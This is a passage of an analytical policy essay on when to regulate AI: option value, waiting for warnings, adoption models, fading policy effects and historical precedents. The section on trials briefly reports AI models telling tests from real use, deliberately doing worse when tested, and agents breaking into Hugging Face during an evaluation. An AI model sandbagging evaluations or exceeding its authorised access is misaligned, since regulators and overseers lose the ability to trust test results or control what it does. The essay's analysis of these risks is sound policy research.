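Calculations like Shulman and Thornley's compare acting now with never acting. A government can also wait, learn more and decide later. Waiting is the better plan if the evidence comes soon enough to use and the delay rules out no important options, but both conditions are in doubt for AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how a decision should change when one of the choices is permanent and better information is on the way. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 12. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to prove worth 20 or nothing. The valley is worth 10 on average, so the dam looks better. But if the government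 will know the valley's value next year, it can wait, then build the dam only if the valley turns out to be worthless. That plan is worth 16 on average, minus the electricity lost by waiting a year. The extra 4 is the option value, which is what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average, as in the first calculation, take irreversible steps too often. Such a step is still justified if its benefits outweigh the value of keeping the choice open. That value is zero if nobody expects to learn anything that would change the decision.

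The argument gives some support to slowing AI down, because some uses of it are hard to undo. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even if they turn out to harm learning.

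But restrictions can be hard to undo too, because agencies and companies grow up around a law and then defend it. Delay can also do permanent harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a recent working paper, considers the best time to develop superintelligence purely from the standpoint of people alive today. From that standpoint, delay matters because about 60 million people die each year, and a cure that arrives a year late cannot help those who died waiting for it.

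The benefit of delaying superintelligence by a year depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a one-point reduction saves an expected 80 million lives, so a year's delay would be worthwhile even if superintelligence could prevent every death that year. If a year of research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, it saves an expected 8 million lives, and the delay would lose more lives than it saves if superintelligence could prevent more than about one in seven of that year's deaths.

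Delay also prolongs our exposure to other existential risks, but these look small by comparison. McAleese puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 3% a century, adds only about 0.03 percentage points a year. On McAleese's figures, delay therefore reduces the total risk. But his estimate that each year of delay lowers AI risk by one point comes from assuming that aligning AI would take about fifty years, and nobody knows whether it would.

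Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse. A temporary limit on releasing model weights is easier to reverse than a release. But a permanent ban on a whole field of research might be harder to reverse than letting a few laboratories continue under supervision.

### When waiting pays

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a loss of 100. A measure taken now costs 1 and would halve that loss. The expected cost of acting now is then 1 plus 5% of 50, or 3.5.

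If the government waits, it pays nothing unless it receives a warning. A warning that comes in time allows it to take a later measure, which costs 2 and also halves the loss. Let *q* be the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real. (In the example of the twenty quiet years, *q* was the chance of no warning.) A real danger then costs the government 52 with a timely warning and 100 without one, so the expected cost of waiting is

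0.05 × [52*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 5 − 2.4*q*.

Waiting is better if *q* is above 0.625. If a timely warning were certain, waiting would cost 2.6, so the option value would be 0.9. The saving comes from the 95% of cases in which the danger is not real, so the government never pays for a measure.

If the chance of danger is 1% instead of 5%, acting now is worse than waiting, however likely a warning is. Acting now has an expected loss of 1.5, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 1, even if no warning ever comes. Acting now is better if the chance of danger is above 1/(50 − 48*q*). That threshold is 2% if there will be no warning, about 15% if *q* is 0.9, and 50% if a timely warning is certain. Two officials who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree about whether to act now, because one is more confident that a timely warning will come.

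A warning is useful only if signs of the danger appear before the harm, the signs convince policymakers, the policymakers agree on a measure, and the measure takes full effect before the point of no return. Even if each of these four steps has an 85% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, *q* is only 0.52, and waiting would be the worse plan.

Whether to act now or wait depends on the lead time, which is how long a policy takes to put into effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a persuasive warning, and that it is equally likely to come at any point in the twenty years before the harm. For a rule that takes two years, *q*, the chance that the warning comes early enough to act on, is 0.8 × 18/20, or 0.72, so the government should wait. For a treaty that takes fifteen years, *q* is 0.8 × 5/20, or 0.2, so the government should start now. With these figures, acting now is better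 if the lead time is longer than about four and a half years.

A government can also shorten the lead time without adopting the measure. Suppose the treaty costs 3 whether countries sign it now or later. Signing it now has an expected cost of 5.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Waiting unprepared has an expected cost of about 4.5. If negotiators drafted the text in advance and engineers worked out how to check compliance, so that the treaty needed only three more years, *q* would rise to 0.68 and the expected cost of waiting would fall to 3.4. That preparation is worth doing if it costs less than about 1.1.

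The answer also depends on whether the measure can be reversed. If the government can cancel the original measure and recover half its cost when it learns there is no danger, acting now costs about 3.0 instead of 3.5, and waiting is better only if *q* is above 0.82. If the measure instead permanently destroys benefits worth another 1, acting now costs 4.5, and waiting is better whenever *q* is above 0.21.

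The same method applies to the ban on releasing AI models and the research programme, using their invented costs of $10 trillion and $1 billion. Suppose the government could still adopt either one after a warning, at the same cost and with the same effect. For someone who accepts the AI experts' 3% estimate, the ban is worth adopting now only if *q* is below 0.59. For a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12%, the ban is never worth adopting now, but the research is worth starting now unless *q* is above 0.90. For research, *q* is almost certainly lower than that, because research takes years to produce results.

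### Two dilemmas

The example assumes that an early measure works as well as a late one and costs half as much. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued that effectiveness and cost both change as a technology spreads. While a technology is new, people could control it easily but don't know what effects it will have. He noted, for example, that early in the twentieth century a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people know the effects, the economy depends on the technology, and control is slow and expensive.

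The example can show both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. If the government knows so little that its early measure cuts the loss by a quarter instead of a half, acting now costs 4.75, and waiting is better once *q* exceeds about 0.1. If instead AI has become so entrenched that the late measure costs 20 rather than 2, waiting can at best equal acting now, even if a timely warning is certain. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

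Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in a report with more than 100 contributing experts. It is the second in a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge's dilemma would arise even if a technology developed slowly, whereas the evidence dilemma is worse when progress is fast, because each new system may arrive before researchers have understood the last one.

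The report was soon out of date. It used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do programming tasks that took a person about half an hour. METR's three-hour result for an Anthropic model came about five months later.

Rules can go out of date just as quickly. Several governments decided that AI models needed extra precautions if developers had trained them with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since made models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so some dangerous systems may fall below the threshold. These rules were easy to write and check, but they depended on how developers built AI at the time. A rule meant to work in the 2050s is much more likely to go out of date.

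Governments can get some of the missing evidence by asking developers for it. Developers know what data they used and what went wrong in testing, but keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In the worked example, these measures raise *q*. They cost far less than a ban, and they remain useful if the danger differs from the one people expected.

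If the danger is decades away, the evidence dilemma is less pressing than Bengio and colleagues suggest, because legislatures have time to pass a law and revise it. But that time helps little if the danger first appears in a new kind of system that spreads within months.

### Learning by waiting

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, its chance of striking is the same each year until it does. When it strikes, each industry using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those industries can't switch back. The planner learns about the risk only as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one less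 likely.

Their example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of twenty years. The disaster would do damage to an industry equal to one to five times its output, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology would be unable to switch back. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to 8.4% after twenty years without one and 3.3% after forty.

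The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every industry switches in about 40 years. Surprisingly, the switch takes longer, almost 60 years, if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. After 40 years, about 78% of industries should have switched in the first case and only 30% in the second.

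In this model, a faster-improving technology deserves more caution because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of it. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

The 40 and 60 years depend on an invented rate of learning and on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so they are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey's estimate of about 10% for existential risk and doubled it to cover other misuses of AI, but the damage in their model, five times an industry's output, is far smaller than extinction. Actual adoption has also been much faster than either of their curves. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using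 leading AI systems every week about three years after ChatGPT appeared. It is therefore too late to make much of the choice the model describes for today's systems, but not for more capable ones that developers have yet to release.

Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon, and industries will sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. This conclusion depends less on the exact figures. For example, a social media company may profit from an AI that spreads false information, even if the AI is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax designed for each industry could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

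### Learning by use

The case for delay looks different if people have to use a technology to find out whether it is harmful. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares this situation with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that in each period, using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If no one can learn more about the harm, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. When people learn by using AI, the chance of discovering the harm after the first period equals the share of the economy that used it. When they learn through laboratory research, suppose that chance is 50%. Gans's equations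 then give these results for two planners, one just optimistic enough to adopt AI without learning and the other slightly too pessimistic.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Best first-period adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | Best first-period adoption if the chance of harm is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | All | None |
| By use | Yes | All | All |
| By use | No | 69% | 42% |
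| In the laboratory | Yes | All | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |

When people can learn whether AI is safe by using it and can reverse course, even the pessimistic planner should adopt AI everywhere. The first period loses 0.12 on average, but there is a 72% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, so the whole plan is worth about 0.53. If people learn by use but adoption is permanent, both planners should try AI in part of the economy. If adoption is permanent but the harm can be found in a laboratory, both should wait.

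Slower adoption of AI therefore improves the evidence only if researchers can keep learning without more people using it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models produce their answers, can advance while a model stays in the laboratory. Slower adoption also helps when a harm takes years to show, because faster adoption would put more people at risk before anyone had seen the results. For example, nobody can tell after six months whether students who rely on AI will think less well as adults.

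When a harm depends on how people and institutions respond to AI, we learn about it by using AI. Gans points out that generative AI may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but may also give them new ways to learn, and a laboratory experiment can't easily show which effect is larger. The gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe might also appear only after wide adoption. Trying AI in a few places first would reveal some of that loss, but not the part caused by competition between whole economies.

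Learning about AI's risks by using it makes little sense for the most extreme danger. In Gans's model, damage grows in proportion to adoption, so using AI in 1% of the economy does 1% of the harm that full adoption would do. That assumption is reasonable for job losses, false information and cyberattacks, the harms he mainly has in mind. But a single system that escaped human control might do all the damage by itself and leave nobody to apply what was learned.

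Gans also suggests ways to make a mistake easier to correct. For example, governments could fund research into several different AI designs, so that there is something to switch to if the main one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where military requirements influenced which reactors were built and other designs might have been safer or more efficient. An alternative design has option value even if nobody ends up needing it.

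### Trials and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also assumes that use produces information, but in its model the developer is more optimistic about the risk than the regulator, who can't observe what the developer believes. A trial with a limited number of users may reveal how harmful the system is, and larger trials are more likely to do so. For example, if a trial of 10,000 users were certain to produce useful information, one of 100 users might have a 10% chance and one of 2,500 a 50% chance. The chance rises fastest with the first few users, so a trial of some size is nearly always worthwhile if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards.

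Economists would usually make the developer pay for the harm. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm and adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first allows full release or limits the system to a trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

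An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, and favoured testing combined with liability for harm. The newer result depends heavily on the regulator judging the risk correctly, because the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, the same policy blocks useful systems.

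More than 50 financial regulators have already adopted schemes for limited trials, which test new products on a few customers. In AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026. When they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its social risks.

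Guerreiro and colleagues' model is less useful when a release is permanent. In this case they give the second period no weight, so the regulator approves any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. That leaves out the chance to learn from a small permanent release before deciding on a larger one, which is what makes partial adoption worthwhile in Gans's model.

All of these models are also built on the assumption that a system is more likely to be safe if testers find nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that in experiments some have deliberately done worse when tested. A dangerous AI model that behaves well in the trial would pass, and the regulator would become more confident for no good reason. Trials can also be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an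 evaluation. Trials are still useful for finding ordinary faults, but passing one is weak evidence that a system is safe if it has reason to hide what it can do.

### Which work to do early

People who are sure that a distant danger deserves attention still have to decide what to do first. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value of most work depends heavily on when people do it. He compared looking far ahead to being nearsighted, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help.

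Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She might later find out that another danger was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. McAleese argues that many safety experiments require a working AI model, and that their results may not apply to a system built differently.

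Ord thought some kinds of work were nevertheless best done early:

- **Setting the course.** If people are preparing for the wrong danger, they lose less by finding out sooner.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** Someone who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth.** Money invested early can pay for about twice as much work two or three decades later, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people could yield a hundred hours of later work. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
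- **Work that has to happen in sequence.** Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research is similar. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years' head start.

He also allowed for some specific research at the beginning. It could show whether the danger was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics, and keep supporters interested. Those are all ways of setting the course or helping the field grow, so they fit his argument.

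Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most of the specific research until later. The transformer did not yet exist when he wrote, which supports part of his case for delaying that research. But AI progressed faster than those experts expected, which left less time for the research than his plan allowed.

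A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose an hour of specific research is worth 0.1 today if the danger is distant and 1 if it is close, while an hour spent on growth is worth 10 if the danger is distant and nothing if it is close. If the danger is certainly distant, growth is a hundred times as valuable as research. With a 30% chance that it is close, growth is still about nineteen times as valuable, but with a 95% chance, research is better. These multiples come from Ord's guesses, but they suggest that his advice holds even with a moderate chance of early danger. That chance is still a reason to divide the work, because a field with nobody doing specific research would be helpless if the danger came early. Ord later considered how people should spread their work across many possible dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

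His argument is about people who want to reduce existential risk, but it applies to governments with little change. Officials who understand AI, and laboratories that can test it independently, will be useful whatever form the danger takes. Detailed rules for a particular design are better left until someone has built it, unless they would then take effect too late.

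## Whether policy made now can affect a risk decades away

Even a well-timed measure achieves nothing unless it is working when the danger arrives. A later government may repeal it, companies may find ways around it, or AI may change so much that it no longer applies. And if lawmakers would have adopted the same measure a few years later anyway, acting early gains only those few years.

### How effects fade

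Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *f* that something cancels a policy's effect. The chance that the effect survives *n* years is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Chance of cancellation each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |

Fading reduces a policy's value in the same way discounting does, and the two reductions compound. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points in thirty years was worth $182 billion at a 3% discount rate, counting only Americans. If the effect fades at 2% a year, the value drops to about $99 billion, and at 5% it drops to $39 billion. A $50 billion measure would therefore be worth its cost if its effect faded at 2% a year, but not at 5%. The $1 billion research programme seemed worthwhile even to sceptics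 who put the risk at 0.12%. If its effect faded at 5% a year, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 0.14%.

A rule's effect can fade because the rule is repealed or because lawmakers would eventually have passed it anyway. Suppose a rule has a 2% chance of repeal each year, and that if it had failed, lawmakers would have had a 3% chance of passing it each year afterward. After thirty years, only about 22% of the difference made by passing it now would remain.

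The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same idea to ask whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. In his model, an intervention raises by *p* the chance that the world is in some better state, such as one in which civilisation has survived. That state is worth *v* a year more than the alternative. Nullifying events occur at a yearly rate *r*, and after the first one the state of the world no longer depends on the intervention. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the intervention saved. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the intervention is

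*p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

which is close to *pv*/*r* if the period is very long.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, reducing existential risk is better only if *r* is below 0.000000012 a year. If people eventually settle other star systems, the limit rises to 0.000135. Both limits depend on a guess that $1 million lowers the risk by two in a hundred trillion. If $1 million instead lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value, the limit would be about 0.006 even if people never left the solar system.

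These limits apply to effects that have to last into Tarsney's far future, which begins 1,000 years from now. A rule with a 2% chance of lapsing each year is far too short-lived by that standard, but it has a better than even chance of still working in the 2050s. If it prevents a catastrophe then, it doesn't need to last any longer, because people can go on surviving without it. Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values fade faster than survival does, because later generations can undo them or could have made them anyway.

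### Policies that passed by a few votes

Whether a measure is worth its cost can depend on whether the rate is 2% or 5%, and there is some evidence about which is more realistic. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

Freitas-Groff compared only policies whose votes fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote had almost the same support as one that won 49.5%, so any later difference between the two groups should mostly come from the result of the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

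Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The effect therefore faded mainly because states later adopted policies that voters had first rejected. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades and changed slowly after that.

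Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about fifty years. That makes a 2% yearly decay rate slightly too pessimistic over thirty years and much too pessimistic over a century, after which it would leave only 13% of the effect. He thinks the effect lasts mainly because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Important policies lasted about as long as minor ones. He found no evidence that a policy wins supporters after it passes, so a bad policy could last as long as a good one.

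AI rules would probably be less persistent. Freitas-Groff found less persistence when a policy directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote, and AI affects many people and gets heavy coverage. Persistence also seemed weaker for taxes and for laws in Congress, where a rejected proposal often passed later in a diluted form. Many AI rules would be as easy to dilute, for example by raising the minimum size of model they cover.

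The larger problem is that a law can remain in force after it has stopped being useful. State referendums often concern matters that change slowly, while AI developers can replace their methods within a few years and train models in another country. Suppose an AI rule has a 55% chance of still making a political difference after thirty years, and a 5% chance each year of becoming irrelevant because of technical change. On average, only about 12% of its effect then survives. Freitas-Groff similarly suggests that political persistence is so strong that a policy's impact may depend more on whether technology makes it obsolete than on whether it survives politically.

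### When nobody can tell whether a policy helps

The fading calculation assumes that a policy is useful until something cancels it. But the policy's distant effects might be harmful, and it may be impossible to say whether benefit or harm is more likely, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* begins with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and everything those children do may matter far more than the help did. These effects do not shrink over time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is another, equally plausible, in which not helping her does. The expected difference from these effects is therefore zero, so people can ignore them when deciding whether to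 help.

Greaves is more troubled by cases where we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets, for example, prevent children from dying of malaria, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. We can't assume that these arguments balance just because they are inconclusive. Greaves thinks large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, are also cases of this kind.

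Requiring developers to have a licence to train the most capable AI models might make them more careful. It might also push development into countries with weaker rules, or write into law a safety test that later systems can pass while still being dangerous. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that the way people frame AI's problems now could become hard to change as public opinion and business interests settle around it.

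Here are invented figures for two views of the licensing rule, each of which a reasonable official might hold.

| Result of the rule | Change in risk (percentage points) | Chance, on the hopeful view | Chance, on the gloomy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers take more care | −0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| Development moves elsewhere | +0.04 | 20% | 40% |
| A bad standard becomes fixed | +0.02 | 20% | 20% |
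| **Expected change in risk** | | **−0.006** | **+0.008** |

An official who finds both views reasonable, and has no grounds for choosing between them, can't say whether the rule makes people safer. Greaves suggests representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. She considers several principles for acting on such a set. The most permissive lets the official either pass or reject the rule, since each choice is best on one of the views. Under the strictest, both choices are wrong. The principle she finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible, which fits the discomfort people feel in such cases.

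Greaves also gives the strongest reply. Choosing a degree, taking a job and deciding whether to have children all involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make these choices with some arbitrary judgement, and few think the uncertainty should stop them from choosing. Rejecting the licensing rule also has distant effects that are just as hard to assess, so cluelessness is not a reason to do nothing.

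This reply permits officials to act, but it doesn't give them a reason to think the rule helps. They need evidence for that, and some of it could arrive early. If a few years of licensing showed that development was not going to move elsewhere, the gloomy official would put the chance of more care at 67% and the chance of a bad standard at 33%. The expected change in risk would then be −0.013 points, and both views would favour the rule. A bad standard is harder to guard against, because it might look adequate until a dangerous system passed the test. Freitas-Groff's findings suggest that the standard could have been in force for decades by then.

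### Four attempts to act early

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than any that existed. In 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon, he applied for a secret British patent on the chain reaction. He did not know which element would sustain one, and by 1938 he had given up looking and told the British Admiralty it could drop the patent. After German chemists then split the uranium atom, Szilard began urging physicists to keep their results from Germany.

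Katja Grace studied Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) recounts that Szilard persuaded scientists to withhold many sensitive results. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi, who opposed secrecy, agreed to accept the majority's decision. Within days the group learned that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was publishing his results. Joliot-Curie later declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and that paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

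Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons. Szilard's forecasts were excellent, but his plan needed every leading laboratory to cooperate, and it largely ended when one refused. An agreement among AI companies to keep a dangerous method secret would have the same weakness.

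The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 had more control. Three years earlier, Paul Berg's team at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg stopped the experiment after a colleague objected to putting the combined DNA into living bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports that a committee Berg chaired called for a voluntary pause on some kinds of experiment in July 1974, and that every laboratory complied. The conference ended the pause and drew up safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health then made a condition of funding.

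The scientists feared that a new microbe might soon escape and infect people. They had little evidence either way, and several eminent biologists thought the fears excessive. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference, the specific dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent, but laboratories became safer in general. The conference also plausibly averted regulation, which may or may not have been good. Its guidelines worked partly because researchers depended on public grants. Governments have much less influence of this kind over AI companies that raise their own money.

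The American asteroid survey addressed a danger whose timing nobody knew. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit Earth once in several hundred thousand years on average, but astronomers knew from craters and physics what such an impact could do. In 1998 NASA aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years, and it reached the target a few years late. None of those it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2020, but by then astronomers had found less than half. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

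The asteroid survey has replaced an average risk with fairly detailed knowledge of where the largest objects will go, though it has not deflected any of them. That knowledge lasts because asteroids will follow the same physics in 2050 as they did in 1998. A survey of today's AI systems could not provide similar assurance about systems that nobody has built.

Climate policy is the closest precedent for policy on a danger decades away. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Scientists expected the doubling in the 21st century. The Charney report explained that the oceans could delay the warming for decades, and warned in its foreword that a government that waited to see the effects might act too late.

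Governments mostly waited. They agreed to a framework treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, which the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since the Charney report. But some early work helped. Decades of public research and subsidies contributed to a fall of more than 95% in the price of solar panels, which is not reversed when a government leaves a treaty.

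The climate case suggests that a good forecast may not be enough to produce effective policy. Charney's committee had a physical model, measurements of rising carbon dioxide and broad scientific agreement, none of which AI forecasters have for an existential catastrophe. But cutting emissions meant changing how the whole world produced energy, so the climate case is weaker evidence about cheaper measures such as research.

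### Why these cases are a poor sample

MIRI investigated Szilard and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes, and both look less impressive after Grace's work. Choosing well-known cases also leaves out warnings that came to nothing and precautions against dangers since forgotten. It may miss successes too, since people rarely remember disasters that didn't happen. To find out how often early action works, researchers would have to list warnings as people make them and follow every one.

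The cases also provide little evidence about acting decades ahead. Among other things, Grace looked for action that began at least fifteen years before the expected event. Szilard's patent preceded the bomb by only eleven years, the scientists at Asilomar feared an immediate danger, and the asteroid survey wasn't a response to any particular expected impact. That leaves climate change, and one case can't establish a success rate. Grace also judged that the danger from recombinant DNA was less novel than the danger from AI, and that concern about it had more support from leading scientists in the field, so the scientists at Asilomar had an easier task.

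### Which measures survive technical change

Some people think future AI will differ so much from today's that policy work should wait. Stix and Maas doubt that many researchers firmly hold this view, and they argue that current policy may stay relevant for longer than its critics assume. They offer little direct evidence, but the historical cases suggest that some parts of a policy become outdated much faster than others.

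Detailed technical rules become outdated fastest. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the Asilomar guidelines as scientists learned more, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on research. This was sensible because the danger had turned out to be small. Computing-power thresholds for AI models may lose their effect even though the danger remains, because dangerous systems can use less computing power than the thresholds specify.

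Knowledge can stay useful for decades. In 1979, Charney's committee estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021. Grace found that most of the precautions around Asilomar were useful only if the danger was real. The main exception was better physical containment, which also protected laboratory workers from ordinary microbes. For AI, the equivalents might be ways to secure computer systems or investigate accidents. Research into how one design works is more likely to go out of date, and some findings would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

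Trained people can apply what they know to systems that did not exist when they were students. Someone who is 25 in 2026 will be 54 in 2055 and probably still working. But if 5% of a group leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 21% remain after thirty years, so expertise lasts only if some organisation keeps recruiting. Stix and Maas give the example of the technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

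Institutions can outlast the rules they were set up to manage. The National Institutes of Health created an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in 1974. It was still working four decades later, after most of the original restrictions had gone, and in 2019 its remit was extended to other new biotechnologies. An institution's habits can also last, and they may be bad ones. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the legacy of the Asilomar conference is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule. The organisers had deliberately left military uses and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. If AI companies copied that model, they might also leave out the dangers that are hardest for them to discuss.

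Broad legal powers can cover technologies that lawmakers never imagined. Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949 under a general provision of British patent law that Parliament wrote before anyone had discovered fission. But Grace found that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. A power to inspect AI laboratories or halt a release could also still apply after several changes in technology, but it would do nothing unless officials in 2050 were willing and able to use it. They could also misuse it, and a broader power would let them do more harm.

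A durable policy may depend on later decisions to work, which can outweigh the advantage of lasting longer. Suppose a technical rule has a 20% chance of still applying in thirty years and would then have a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A well-staffed regulator might have a 70% chance of surviving but only a 30% chance of acting in time. With these invented figures, the regulator is about twice as likely to prevent the catastrophe, at 21% against 10%. If it had only a 10% chance of acting in time, its overall chance would fall to 7% and the rule would be the better choice.

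A law can be both lasting and adaptable if it gives a regulator permanent power to require safety tests and lets it set and revise the details through regulations. Developers would be less certain what they must do, and a weak regulator could use the same power to relax the tests. But legislators would not have to guess in 2026 how to test an AI system built in 2055.

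## Choosing policies when the probabilities are disputed

A legislature that leaves the details to a regulator still has to decide how much to do now, and its members may never agree on the chance of catastrophe. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, the right model of events, or how to value the outcomes. There are several rules for choosing a policy under deep uncertainty, and they can lead to different choices from the same facts.

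### One table, several rules

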